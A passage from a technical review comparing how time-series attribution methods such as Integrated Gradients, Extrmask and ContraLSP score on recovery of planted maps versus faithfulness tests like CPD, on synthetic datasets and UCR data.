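| RETAIN | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.031, 0.044 | 0.034, 0.010 |

On Spike, AFO has the best AUPRC, but Integrated Gradients causes the largest drop. This looks like an early version of the later conflict between recovery and CPD, but the evidence is weak. The drop for Integrated Gradients has an error of ±0.146, nearly five times its lead over AFO. Tonekaboni and colleagues also report the drop in the network's accuracy after the same removals, and there AFO comes first with 0.118 and Integrated Gradients fifth with 0.099.

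Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two scores agree on the order of the methods. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Across the eight methods on Spike, AUPRC has a rank correlation of 0.52 with the drop in AUROC and 0.95 with the drop in accuracy, even though the maps and the removed cells are the same in both cases. So how much recovery and faithfulness appear to conflict can depend heavily on how the experimenter measures the drop in performance.

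The large drops for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT may still reflect a real effect, because these methods also marked the later spikes, which can keep the network's predictions at 1 after the first spike is removed.

The choice of recovery score also matters. On Spike, LIME's map had the same AUROC as Integrated Gradients, 0.926, but its AUPRC was 0.010 and removing its top cells hardly affected the network. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that LIME misses the spikes because they are rare. This failure is clear from the AUPRC and the removal test but barely visible in the AUROC.

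FIT leads on both tests on State and Switch-Feature, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that FIT finds the right cells and that the network uses them, because carry-forward favours the same cells as the change-only planted map. On Switch-Feature, neighbouring readings within a state typically differ by about 0.2, so replacing a reading with the one before it barely changes the input. When the state changes, the average of the feature that takes over jumps by between 0.5 and 1.0. Removing a cell therefore has much more effect at a state change than in the middle of a state. A map that marks the right feature throughout each state would do badly on this removal test, even if the network relied on all of those readings.

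FIT's AUROC drop of 0.71 on State also suggests that carry-forward both removes information and pushes many predictions in the wrong direction. Even if the network had started with a perfect AUROC of 1, the drop would leave it at 0.29, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. Carry-forward could cause such errors when the process enters the first state, where the label depends on the second feature. That feature averages 1.6 in the first state and −0.4 in the second. Carrying −0.4 forward in place of 1.6 would change the probability under the label rule from 0.83 to 0.40.

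For the methods below FIT, the two tests give very different results on State. By AUPRC, AFO's map is no better than Integrated Gradients', and both are close to random. Yet removing AFO's top cells lowers the network's AUROC by 0.504, compared with 0.043 for Integrated Gradients. A map can therefore score close to random against a planted map and still pick out cells that strongly affect the network.

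### Recovery and CPD on Switch-Feature

Jang and colleagues used the every-step planted map and measured CPD while removing 10% of the cells, which is 30 of the 300 cells in a Switch-Feature series. They compared 11 methods:

| Method | CPD | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.432 |
| GradSHAP | 0.196 | 0.892 | 0.387 |
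| LIME | 0.195 | 0.949 | 0.391 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.191 | 0.902 | 0.374 |
| AFO | 0.182 | 0.836 | 0.416 |
| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| FIT | 0.106 | 0.522 | 0.437 |
| Dynamask | 0.069 | 0.362 | 0.754 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP have the two highest AUPs and far higher AURs than the gradient methods, but lower CPDs than every gradient method, LIME and both occlusion methods. Jang and colleagues write that the mask methods' success at estimating the planted map "comes at the cost of sacrificing aspects of model explanations".

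The difference in CPD is probably not noise. ContraLSP scores 0.038 below Integrated Gradients, about five times the standard error of the difference, assuming the two results are independent. Extrmask scores 0.022 below, about three standard errors. TIMING's lead over Integrated Gradients is less certain, at 0.012 and under two standard errors.

The recovery scores are also reasonably stable between the two papers. Liu and colleagues tested ten of the same methods on Switch-Feature, and no AUP differs by more than about 0.04. The AURs of the two leading masks vary more. In the earlier experiment, Extrmask scored 0.65 and ContraLSP scored 0.80, both still far above Integrated Gradients at 0.44.

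Removing any 30 cells will change the output somewhat, so a CPD of zero is not a useful baseline for judging how much the masks have lost. Jang and colleagues do not report a random ordering for this dataset, but Dynamask can serve as a rough substitute because its AUP of 0.362 is close to the one third that random selection would give. Measured from Dynamask's CPD of 0.069, Extrmask keeps about 83% of Integrated Gradients' advantage and ContraLSP about 70%. The loss is modest compared with MIMIC-III, where ContraLSP's CPD was close to zero.

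LIME is also hard to reconcile with the idea that methods with good recovery give less faithful explanations. Its AUP of 0.949 is the third highest and within two standard errors of both masks, and its CPD is almost the same as Integrated Gradients'. But LIME has a low AUR, so the evidence for a trade-off depends a good deal on which recovery score is used.

### Rank correlations across methods

If better recovery generally meant lower faithfulness, CPD should have a negative rank correlation with both AUP and AUR. The published scores give these values:

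| Methods included | CPD and AUP | CPD and AUR |
|---|---|---|
| Switch-Feature, all 11 | +0.29 | −0.55 |
| Without Extrmask and ContraLSP | +0.77 | −0.25 |
| Without FIT and Dynamask | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| Without the three learned masks | +0.66 | +0.07 |
| State, ten methods other than TIMING | +0.94 | +0.07 |

Across all 11 methods on Switch-Feature, higher AUP goes with slightly higher CPD, but the sign of this correlation depends on which methods are included. Extrmask and ContraLSP lower it because they rank at the top on AUP and in the lower half on CPD. FIT and Dynamask raise it because they rank at the bottom on both.

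Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between CPD and AUP is 0.91, because FIT and Dynamask are far behind the other methods on both scores. CPD and AUP agree on which maps are very poor but disagree on the order of the good ones, where the differences are much smaller.

AUR conflicts with CPD more strongly, but almost entirely because of the learned masks. Among the other eight methods, AUR has no clear relationship with CPD. The masks also have high AURs for different reasons. ContraLSP marks most of the planted cells and few others, whereas Dynamask appears to mark roughly 70% of all cells, judging by its low AUP. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute Dynamask's high AUR to a failure of the method. Dynamask's high AUR and low CPD are therefore not evidence that good recovery reduces faithfulness.

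These correlations describe the methods in the table and shouldn't be used to predict how new ones will behave. With 11 independent methods, a rank correlation would need an absolute value above about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither correlation for the full set reaches that. The methods also aren't independent. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have almost identical scores on this dataset, and TIMING is a modification of Integrated Gradients.

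### No conflict on State, but failed masks

The results on State look very different. Garikaparthi and colleagues reprint them alongside the Switch-Feature scores:

| Method | CPD | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.163 | 0.944 | 0.333 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.926 | 0.359 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.162 | 0.922 | 0.357 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.158 | 0.882 | 0.303 |
| GradSHAP | 0.156 | 0.857 | 0.315 |
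| AFO | 0.143 | 0.809 | 0.374 |
| FIT | 0.057 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| Extrmask | 0.055 | 0.557 | 0.012 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.335 | 0.506 |
| ContraLSP | 0.025 | 0.495 | 0.015 |

On State, LIME has the highest AUP, and no method has a higher CPD. TIMING's recovery scores, an AUP of 0.921 and an AUR of 0.355, are almost the same as those of Integrated Gradients. The six methods at the top of the table rank in the same order on CPD and AUP, except that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients tie on CPD. From State alone, one would conclude that CPD and AUP measure much the same thing.

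However, the State results can't show whether the masks sacrifice faithfulness for recovery, because the masks recovered almost nothing in this experiment. The AURs of Extrmask and ContraLSP mean that they gave planted cells an average score of between 0.01 and 0.02. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on State, Extrmask had an AUP of 0.87 and an AUR of 0.77, and ContraLSP had 0.90 and 0.81.

Dynamask's AUR fell from 0.79 to 0.51 between the papers, while no AUP or AUR for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradSHAP, LIME, FIT or the two occlusion methods differed by more than about 0.035. A major change in the data or the network would probably have affected some of those other scores as well, so the drop seems to come from how Jang and colleagues fitted the masks on State.

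A size penalty that was too strong for the network could explain the low scores, since such a penalty also ruined Extrmask's recovery in Enguehard's experiments. Jang and colleagues do not discuss the scores, and it's hard to say more without the fitted masks.

A nearly empty mask also makes CPD hard to interpret. The test removes 60 of the 600 cells in a State series. If fewer than 60 cells have a score clearly above zero, the remaining removals depend on tiny differences or on how the software breaks ties. ContraLSP's CPD of 0.025 is only half Dynamask's, even though Dynamask's AUP is what random selection would give. This is good evidence that the ContraLSP maps in this experiment were useless for finding influential cells, but it isn't evidence about a ContraLSP mask that recovers the planted map well.

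The high rank correlation between CPD and AUP on State comes partly from failed learned masks, and the low one on Switch-Feature comes partly from successful ones. The results are more consistent when all learned masks are excluded from both datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.66 on Switch-Feature and very close to 1 on State.

### The case for and against a trade-off

If there is a trade-off, then beyond some point a method can improve its recovery only by becoming less faithful. The best evidence for one comes from the two successful masks on Switch-Feature, where ContraLSP's AUR is 0.106 higher than Extrmask's and its CPD is 0.016 lower. Both differences are well outside the standard errors. ContraLSP also has a lower CPD than Extrmask on MIMIC-III, where both are below Integrated Gradients. But the two methods differ in their substitutions, size penalties and smoothing, so the comparison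 doesn't isolate the effect of better recovery. ContraLSP's AUP on Switch-Feature is also slightly lower than Extrmask's, so only AUR suggests a trade-off there.

On Switch-Feature, TIMING, LIME and Extrmask are the only methods that no other method beats on both CPD and AUP. Across the three, in that order, AUP rises from 0.926 to 0.949 to 0.978, while CPD falls from 0.208 to 0.195 to 0.174. Selecting methods this way guarantees that pattern, because a method that was better than another on both scores would have eliminated it from the list. The pattern is therefore not evidence of a trade-off between the scores and shows only that no existing method leads on both.

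TIMING provides a cleaner comparison because it changes only one part of Integrated Gradients, the path along which it collects gradients. On Switch-Feature, TIMING's CPD is higher than that of Integrated Gradients by 0.012, its AUP by 0.008 and its AUR by 0.001. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gain in CPD reduced recovery.

The word "sacrificing" also fits poorly with how the masks work. Extrmask and ContraLSP never use the planted map during fitting, so they can't directly trade faithfulness for recovery. The trade could happen indirectly if researchers chose the penalties and other settings that gave the best AUP and AUR. Developing a method over several papers on the same synthetic datasets might have the same effect, even if nobody intended it.

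CPD at 10% also tests only part of the planted map, since it removes 30 cells from a Switch-Feature series and the map marks 100. A mask can include all 100 and still get a lower CPD if it doesn't rank the most influential ones first. CPP would have shown whether the lowest-ranked cells in each map could be removed with little effect on the prediction, but Jang and colleagues do not report it for the synthetic data. They also do not state which substitution they used on these datasets.

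It seems safe to conclude that, on Switch-Feature, two masks that recover the planted map very well select less influential cells for the first 30 removals than gradient methods do. The evidence does not establish a general trade-off, because the masks failed on State, leaving only one synthetic dataset where good recovery came with lower CPD.

The evidence also comes from only one kind of network, a single-layer GRU. Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, which helps to rule out an unlucky split of the data, but they tested convolutional networks and Transformers only on MIMIC-III. They also do not report how accurately the GRU predicted the synthetic labels. If it had learned something different from the label rule, further repetitions might reproduce the same conflict each time.

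A better test would change one setting of a mask and measure both scores. Liu and colleagues changed one setting when they removed ContraLSP's trend function, which smooths the mask over time. AUP fell from 0.98 to 0.92 on Switch-Feature and from 0.90 to 0.77 on State, while AUR stayed at about 0.80 on both. If the trend function raises AUP by making the mask less faithful, removing it should raise CPD. We can't tell from their results whether it does, because they ran their removal tests only on MIMIC-III.

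## Why a map can match the planted truth and score lower on faithfulness

ContraLSP and Extrmask recover Switch-Feature's planted map very well, yet their CPDs are lower than Integrated Gradients'. No published experiment isolates the reason. Six causes are plausible, and several may act at once. Some of the reasoning behind them follows from arithmetic on the published recipes, a little has experimental support, and the rest is conjecture.

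### Ties in a nearly binary mask

The planted map in Switch-Feature marks 100 cells without ranking them, so a mask can match it perfectly without ranking them either. The CPD test removes only 30 cells, so its result depends heavily on which cells are ranked first.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose 30 of the planted cells each move the output by 0.03, the other 70 each move it by 0.01, the 200 unmarked cells do nothing, and the effects simply add up. Two maps of this model then get these scores:

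| Map | AUP | AUR | CPD, 30 removals | CPD, 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores proportional to effect | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| Planted cells all 1, others 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.60 |

All 100 planted cells tie for first place in the second map. If the software picks 30 of them at random, it gets nine strong cells and 21 weak ones on average, for an expected CPD of 9 × 0.03 + 21 × 0.01 = 0.48. The second map has perfect recovery but about half the first map's CPD.

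So ties can produce the divergence, but whether they explain the published scores depends on how uneven the real effects are, which can be roughly estimated from the label rule. Suppose the network applies the rule exactly, using the correct state, and each removed cell is replaced with zero. Removing a planted reading of 0.5 then changes that step's probability by 0.12, and removing one of 1.3 changes it by 0.29. Over the whole distribution of planted readings, the average change is about 0.20, and the largest 30% of changes average about 0.27. A complete tie would therefore lower CPD by roughly a quarter from its best possible value. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, ContraLSP scored 19% below Integrated Gradients and Extrmask 11% below, so ties alone could account for the whole gap.

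The masks seem to have many ties. ContraLSP cuts off every gate setting above 1, so all those cells get the same score. Mask entropy is zero when every planted cell scores 0 or 1. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues on Switch-Feature, it was about 900 for ContraLSP, 6,900 for Extrmask and 16,900 for Integrated Gradients, and CPD rises in the same order. Three methods are not much evidence, and Dynamask doesn't fit the pattern, but its mask has the separate problem of marking cells almost indiscriminately.

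If this explanation is right, most of the gap should close with 100 removals instead of 30, because ties among the planted cells would no longer matter. But Jang and colleagues report only the 10% figure for the synthetic data. Another check would be to rank ContraLSP's cells by their gate settings before the cutoff, although a larger setting does not necessarily mean a larger effect.

### A state the network has to infer

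Because the network has to infer the hidden state from the readings, its output can depend on cells that the planted map leaves unmarked.

State is the easier dataset for calculating this dependence. If its printed transition matrix is correct, earlier rows carry no information, and each step is a separate problem. Call the three readings $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The rule uses $x_2$ in the first state and $x_3$ in the second, and the second state has a probability of 0.9 before the model sees the row. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the second state are the prior log-odds, $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, plus a contribution from each reading. For a feature that averages $a$ in the first state and $b$ in the second, with a variance of 0.8 in both, the contribution is

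$$\frac{(x-a)^2 - (x-b)^2}{1.6} .$$

This comes to $-0.25x_1$ for the first feature, $1.5 - 2.5x_2$ for the second and $-1.25 - 2.5x_3$ for the third, ignoring the tiny correlations between features. The probability of the second state given the row is therefore

$$q = \sigma(2.45 - 0.25x_1 - 2.5x_2 - 2.5x_3),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The best possible prediction weights the two versions of the label rule by the probabilities of the two states:

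$$p = (1-q)\,\sigma(x_2) + q\,\sigma(x_3) .$$

All three readings appear in this formula, including the first, which never affects the label. Here is what happens to the prediction in three different rows when a zero replaces one reading:

| Row $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | Prediction | $x_1$ zeroed | $x_2$ zeroed | $x_3$ zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-state average (0.1, 1.6, 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
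| Second-state average (−0.1, −0.4, −1.5) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Boundary (0, 1.6, −0.62) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

In the two average rows, the planted map is roughly right, because zeroing the marked reading has by far the largest effect. Even there, the model doesn't quite follow the label rule. Zeroing $x_2$ in the first row would give 0.50 under the rule, but the model gives 0.59. This is because the altered row looks as if it came from the second state, whose probability rises from 6% to 76%, and the model mostly uses $x_3$ instead.

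In the boundary row, the two states are equally likely. The gradient of the prediction is 0.37 for $x_2$ and 0.42 for $x_3$, and 0.30 of each comes from the change in the inferred state. The planted map marks only one of these readings, depending on the true state, which cannot be determined from the row. Two series could contain this same row with different cells marked, but the ideal model would treat both rows identically, so no faithful map could match the planted truth in both cases.

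Such rows are uncommon. Under the printed recipe, the probability of the second state is between 10% and 90% at only about 9% of steps, and the more likely state is wrong at about 3%. The hidden state therefore causes little disagreement on State, which is consistent with the high AUPs of the gradient methods there.

Switch-Feature is harder to analyse because each state tends to last, so earlier rows help to identify it. Consider the average row of its first state, (0.8, −0.5, −0.2), for which the prediction is 0.69. Zeroing the planted reading would give 0.50 under the label rule. A model without memory that considered all three states equally likely would drop to 0.40, because the altered row resembles the second state. A model that was sure the previous step was in the first state would give 0.49. (Both figures treat the readings at different steps as independent once the states are fixed,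 which is only approximately true.)

Information about the state is thus spread over many cells, planted and unplanted. This may explain some of the high scores that Integrated Gradients gives to unplanted cells, in which case AUP counts correct attributions as errors. It doesn't explain the masks' lower CPD so easily, because a mask that left out cells the network relied on would fail to preserve the prediction. The masks could omit such cells only if neighbouring cells already made the state clear, and nobody has published a test of that.

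### A network that learned something else

A trained network matches the ideal model described above only if training found the best solution. Jang and colleagues don't test whether their network uses the planted cells, and given the recipes, it could easily fail to use them.

On State, a network that used the third feature at every step would apply the wrong rule at about 10% of steps. Its accuracy would still be about 78%, close to the maximum of about 80%, so the shortcut would be hard to spot.

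Switch-Feature is worse in this respect. The planted reading is nearly always positive in the first and third states and negative in the second, so the more likely label depends almost entirely on the state. A network could identify the state by any means, ignore the exact value of the planted reading, and output a fixed probability of about 0.69 or 0.27. Its accuracy would be within a tenth of a percentage point of the maximum. Using the exact value as well would lower the cross-entropy by only about 0.01, from roughly 0.61 to 0.60, so training does little to make the network learn that part of the rule.

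The network would only need to recognise the second state, because the first and third lead to the same output. In the second state, the second feature has its lowest average, and the first and third features add up to 0 on average instead of 0.6. A network that followed the second feature throughout would use an unmarked cell at about 70% of steps.

The published scores suggest that the trained network uses the planted cells. Feature occlusion, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Extrmask work in very different ways, and all have AUPs of at least 0.90 on this network, which would be unlikely if it ignored those cells. But a few very large scores can make AUP high, so the network could still depend more weakly on other cells. A direct test would compare the network's output with the ideal prediction at rows where the label rule and a shortcut disagree.

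### Penalties that suit the generator

A mask depends on its penalties as well as on the model. If the penalties happen to match how the planted map was built, they can improve recovery without making the mask more faithful to the model.

The best evidence is an experiment in which Liu and colleagues removed parts of ContraLSP. Removing the smoothing trend function lowered AUP by 0.06 on Switch-Feature and 0.13 on State, while removing the contrastive loss lowered it by only 0.01 and 0.02. Smoothing therefore accounted for most of the improvement in AUP from the two additions.

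Smoothing suits both State and Switch-Feature. In Switch-Feature, each state tends to last, so a mask that repeats its marks from the previous step will usually match the planted map, however much the network relies on the individual cells. ContraLSP also shares each feature's trend network across all the series, so it can favour one feature throughout the dataset. That would help on State if, as the printed matrix implies, the third feature dominates the planted map.

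Smoothing doesn't necessarily harm faithfulness, because it might just remove noise from the optimisation. It also doesn't seem to cause the ties, since removing it lowered mask entropy on Switch-Feature from about 900 to 650, which made the mask even closer to binary.

The size penalty has a larger effect, and here the planted map enters the choice of settings directly. Liu and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the size weight $\alpha$ and the contrastive weight $\beta$ on each dataset and picked the settings by AUP and AUR. The table gives AUP and then AUR as $\alpha$ changes, with $\beta$ at its chosen value:

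| Size weight $\alpha$ | Switch-Feature ($\beta = 2$) | State ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54, 0.97 | 0.52, 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.66, 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.98, 0.80 | 0.77, 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.90, 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.88, 0.23 |

ContraLSP uses $\alpha = 1$ for Switch-Feature and $\alpha = 2$ for State. Judging by AUP and AUR, the Switch-Feature mask covers about 60% of the cells at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 27% at $\alpha = 1$, while the planted map covers a third. Every mask in the table comes from the same objective and explains the same kind of network. The masks at the chosen values of $\alpha$ stand out for their agreement with the planted map, so part of ContraLSP's high recovery reflects knowledge that a user with real data wouldn't have.

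Dynamask had similar help on State. Crabbé and van der Schaar searched only mask sizes between 15% and 35% of the cells, and the true share, one third, is near the top of that range. They also set the weight of the jump penalty to 1 on State but to 0 in the white-box tests and on the hospital records. In the white-box tests they stopped the search at 5%, exactly the true share, but they justified this by showing that the prediction error stopped falling at about that size. That argument is better because it relies on the function being explained and would also work without a planted map.

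Gradient methods have fewer such settings, so researchers have less opportunity to fit them to the planted map. This fitting may lower CPD, but that is conjecture because researchers didn't measure faithfulness on the synthetic data in any of these searches.

### Preserving a prediction and changing it

Learned masks are normally trained to preserve a prediction, whereas CPD is higher when the prediction changes more. The cells that best preserve a prediction can differ from those that change it most, especially when some cells count against the prediction or several carry the same information.

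Jang and colleagues infer from CPD and CPP that the masks give a score of zero to opposing cells on MIMIC-III, but they don't check the signs of the omitted cells directly. The argument also has to distinguish preserving a prediction from strengthening it. If hiding an opposing cell raises the predicted class's probability from 0.7 to 0.8, a loss that compares the full probabilities penalises the change, but a loss that uses only the predicted class as its target rewards it, because 0.8 is closer to 1.

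Even with the full probabilities, a small mask can leave out cells that oppose the prediction by hiding them together with cells that support it. Suppose three cells contribute +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. Hiding the last two leaves the prediction unchanged and reduces the mask to a single cell. Both hidden cells then score zero, although removing either alone would change the output by 0.1. Integrated Gradients would score them +0.1 and −0.1.

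The negative sufficiency scores of Extrmask and ContraLSP on MIMIC-III are consistent with their maps leaving out cells that oppose the prediction. On average, the omitted cells must have lowered the prediction, at least compared with having zeros in their place.

This cause is much less convincing for Switch-Feature. Each step has one planted reading, which always supports the more likely label compared with a reading of zero. A positive reading raises the probability of label 1 above 0.5, and a negative one lowers it below 0.5. If the network follows this rule, no planted cell opposes the prediction at its own step. Opposing effects could still arise through the inferred state or through predictions at other steps, but this needs checking before the explanation for the hospital data is applied here.

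Redundancy may matter more. If either of two high readings is enough to trigger an alarm, a preservation mask can mark one and give the other a score of zero. Removing the marked reading then doesn't change the output, because the other still triggers the alarm. If the unmarked reading ties with hundreds of irrelevant cells, the test may end before removing it, in which case CPD will be zero. A mask trained to change the output would have to mark both. Neighbouring readings in Switch-Feature carry overlapping information about the state, so a milder version of this could happen there.

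In Enguehard's experiment on State, switching from preservation to deletion greatly lowered AUP and raised AUR. It is unclear whether this shows that the objective affects recovery. In the printed deletion objective, a mask value of 0 hides a cell and the penalty pushes all values towards 1, so the important cells are the ones close to 0. If Enguehard scored the mask values without flipping them, a mask that left most of the input unchanged would get an AUP near one third and a high AUR, much like the reported scores. The comparison also measured only recovery, so it doesn't show whether the deletion mask found more influential cells.

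Crabbé and van der Schaar used preservation on State, where they measured recovery. On MIMIC-III, where they measured the effect of replacing the top cells, they used a deletion variant that keeps the important cells close to 1, and Dynamask had the best results in that test. The change of objective suggests that they expected it to matter, but because the data changed too, the two experiments can't show how much. The missing experiment is to fit both kinds of mask to the same network and calculate CPD for each.

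### Readings close to the substitute

Removing a cell has little effect when its substitute is close to the original reading. Under the label rule, a planted reading of 0.05 gives a probability of 0.512, so replacing it with zero lowers the probability by only 0.012, even though the planted map still marks the cell.

How often this happens depends on the substitution. If the tester substitutes zero on Switch-Feature, only about 2% of planted readings lie within 0.2 of the substitute. If the tester uses the feature's average over many series, about 13% do. With the carry-forward that Tonekaboni and colleagues used, most planted cells in the middle of a state are close to their substitute. These figures follow from the recipe, but it's unclear which applies to the published CPDs.

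So this cause is too rare to explain the gap when removed readings are replaced with zeros. It also shouldn't affect every mask equally. Extrmask penalises large substitutions, so its substitutes tend to be near zero, and replacing a reading that is already near zero changes little. ContraLSP is trained to produce substitutes that resemble a different kind of series. Replacing a reading of 0.05 with, say, −0.6 would change the prediction noticeably, so ContraLSP is more likely to mark it. That would raise its AUR and waste one of the 30 removals in a CPD test with zeros. ContraLSP does have a higher AUR and a lower CPD than Extrmask on Switch-Feature, but the ties in its mask would also lead to that result.

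In this example, ContraLSP's score would faithfully describe what happens if the reading becomes −0.6, while CPD measures what happens if it becomes zero. A low CPD therefore doesn't always mean that a map misdescribes the model, because the map and the test may use different comparisons.

### A sufficient set as an explanation

Defenders of learned masks can object that CPD tests for something the masks were not designed to provide. As Crabbé and van der Schaar, and also Enguehard, explain, the masks are trained to find a small set of cells that is enough to reproduce the prediction, and such a set can be a good explanation of it. The cells need not be ranked, and when readings are redundant, the set should leave out some influential ones.

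This objection seems right about CPD. In the alarm example, either reading alone is a correct minimal set, yet CPD can score it zero. CPD also never tests whether the cells in a mask are jointly sufficient. CPP comes closer, but a set that preserves the final prediction exactly could still have a poor CPP if the output moved up and down during the removals.

It's less clear that the masks achieve their own aim. On MIMIC-III, the cells selected by Extrmask and ContraLSP exaggerate the prediction instead of preserving it. This puts their sufficiency scores far below zero, so they seem to do best only because they have the lowest values. Dynamask, TIMING and Integrated Gradients all score within half a percentage point of zero, but that isn't conclusive either, because positive and negative errors can cancel when averaged over patients, and even feature occlusion scores only 1.6. The test also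 fills the hidden cells with zeros, whereas the masks were trained to preserve the prediction with their own substitutes.

A fairer test would keep only the cells each map marks, fill the rest with several different substitutes, and measure the absolute change in each prediction. It would also keep the same number of cells for every map, because a larger set can preserve a prediction more easily. On Switch-Feature, the top 100 cells from each map would be a natural choice. A mask that recovers the planted map well might do better than Integrated Gradients on that test despite a lower CPD, but Jang and colleagues report no sufficiency scores for the synthetic data.

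## Experiments that vary the data, the model or the scoring

Several groups have varied the planted pattern, the network or the removal test on data other than Switch-Feature. None of them tested Extrmask or ContraLSP, but their results are relevant to the possible causes of the gap.

### Changing the planted pattern

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, planted simple patterns in random noise, using the construction that Baer later packaged as xaitimesynth. Each series has one feature and 150 steps, and the pattern is a shift in level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. The classes differ only in the pattern's height in four datasets (1 in class 0, 2 in class 1) and only in its length in four others (30 steps in class 0, 60 in class 1).

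The group trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on 1,000 series from each dataset. Both had an accuracy of at least 0.9 on every dataset, except that InceptionTime reached 0.72 on pulses of different heights. The group then explained 300 test series per dataset with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion.

For recovery they rescaled AUPRC so that a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For faithfulness they used the degradation score,

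$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( p(x_i^{\downarrow}) - p(x_i^{\uparrow}) \Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the class, $x_i^{\uparrow}$ is the series without its $i$ highest-scored steps, $x_i^{\downarrow}$ is the series without its $i$ lowest-scored steps, and $m$ is the length of the pattern. The subtraction is there because removing almost anything can disturb a network. Simic, Sabol and Veas, in *Perturbation Effect*, had already argued that the usual removal test misleads on time series. A negative score means that removing the lowest-scored steps did more damage than removing the highest-scored ones.

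Which class had the better maps often depended on the score used. Recovery was higher for class 1 on seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 on six. The rank correlation between the scores, calculated per series and then averaged, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes.

The detailed scores suggest that the network has a lot to do with it. These are the results for sine waves of different heights, with noise in place of the removed steps:

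| Network and method | Recovery, class 0 | Recovery, class 1 | DS, class 0 | DS, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, gradients | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| ResNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| ResNet, feature occlusion | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| InceptionTime, gradients | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| InceptionTime, Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
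| InceptionTime, feature occlusion | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

With ResNet, the class with better recovery has the lower degradation score for all three methods, whereas with InceptionTime it also has the higher degradation score. The data, planted maps and methods are the same for both networks, and both classify almost every series correctly. ResNet may predict class 1 by default when the wave is absent. Removing the wave from a class 1 series would then hardly change the prediction, however good the map was.

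Methods can also rank differently on recovery and degradation. For class 1 pulses of different heights on ResNet, plain gradients have the best recovery (0.31, against 0.28 for Integrated Gradients and 0.27 for feature occlusion) but the worst degradation score with noise (−0.30, against −0.09 and 0.04, respectively). This resembles the reversal on Switch-Feature, although the differences in recovery are small and none of these methods is a learned mask.

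Baer and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat removal scores with caution, because they may not reflect whether a map highlights the features that separate the classes. The warning is fair, but the experiment doesn't show that the removal test is at fault rather than the recovery score. They concede that their recovery score counts the whole window as the correct answer, whereas a network might use only the points where the pattern starts or stops.

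Standardising each series also leaks information about the class into the background, and this may happen in xaitimesynth's worked example. For a level shift of height 2, standardising puts the background at about −0.31 when the shift lasts 30 steps and −0.57 when it lasts 60. Recovery of the longer shift was close to random or worse, at −0.10 for Integrated Gradients on both networks. Some of the attributions scored as errors may describe the network correctly, since it could have used the background to classify the series.

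### Splitting removal scores by class on real data

The same group had first noticed the class effect on real data, in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). They used five attribution methods to explain ResNet and InceptionTime on four datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. They removed up to half of each series in steps of 2% and tried several substitutes: zeros, local averages, two kinds of random noise, two ways of flipping the signal, and a range of constants from −2 to 2.

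They hypothesized that a network may associate the substitute itself with a class. If the network associates a run of zeros with class 0, putting zeros into a class 0 series supports the prediction, and the removal test can't distinguish a good map from a bad one. The scores on FordB, one of the four datasets, roughly fit this pattern. With InceptionTime and feature occlusion, the degradation scores for class 0 cluster around zero under every named substitution, while those for class 1 vary widely.

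To measure the effect, the group subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes, it is

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \tfrac12 \big| \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0 \big| .$$

If both classes have the same number of series, as in the group's samples of 300 per class, this is the score of the worse class. On FordA with zeros, Integrated Gradients scores 0.003 on ResNet and 0.000 on InceptionTime. So for at least one class, removing the steps the map ranks highest had no more effect than removing those it ranks lowest.

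The choice of values that replace the removed time steps can change the sign of a method's score. On Wafer, feature occlusion with InceptionTime has an adjusted score of −0.42 when the replacements are noise and 0.02 when they are zeros. Scores are higher on ElectricDevices, which has seven classes, with 0.23 for feature occlusion on ResNet with zeros. However, averaging over many pairs of classes may hide some of the differences.

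These datasets have no planted maps, so the low scores could come from poor maps as well as from the test. The synthetic experiment partly separates these two causes. Recovery also differed between classes in that experiment, so some of the difference in map quality seems real. But if one trusts the planted map, the removal test often favoured the wrong class.

### Writing the network by hand

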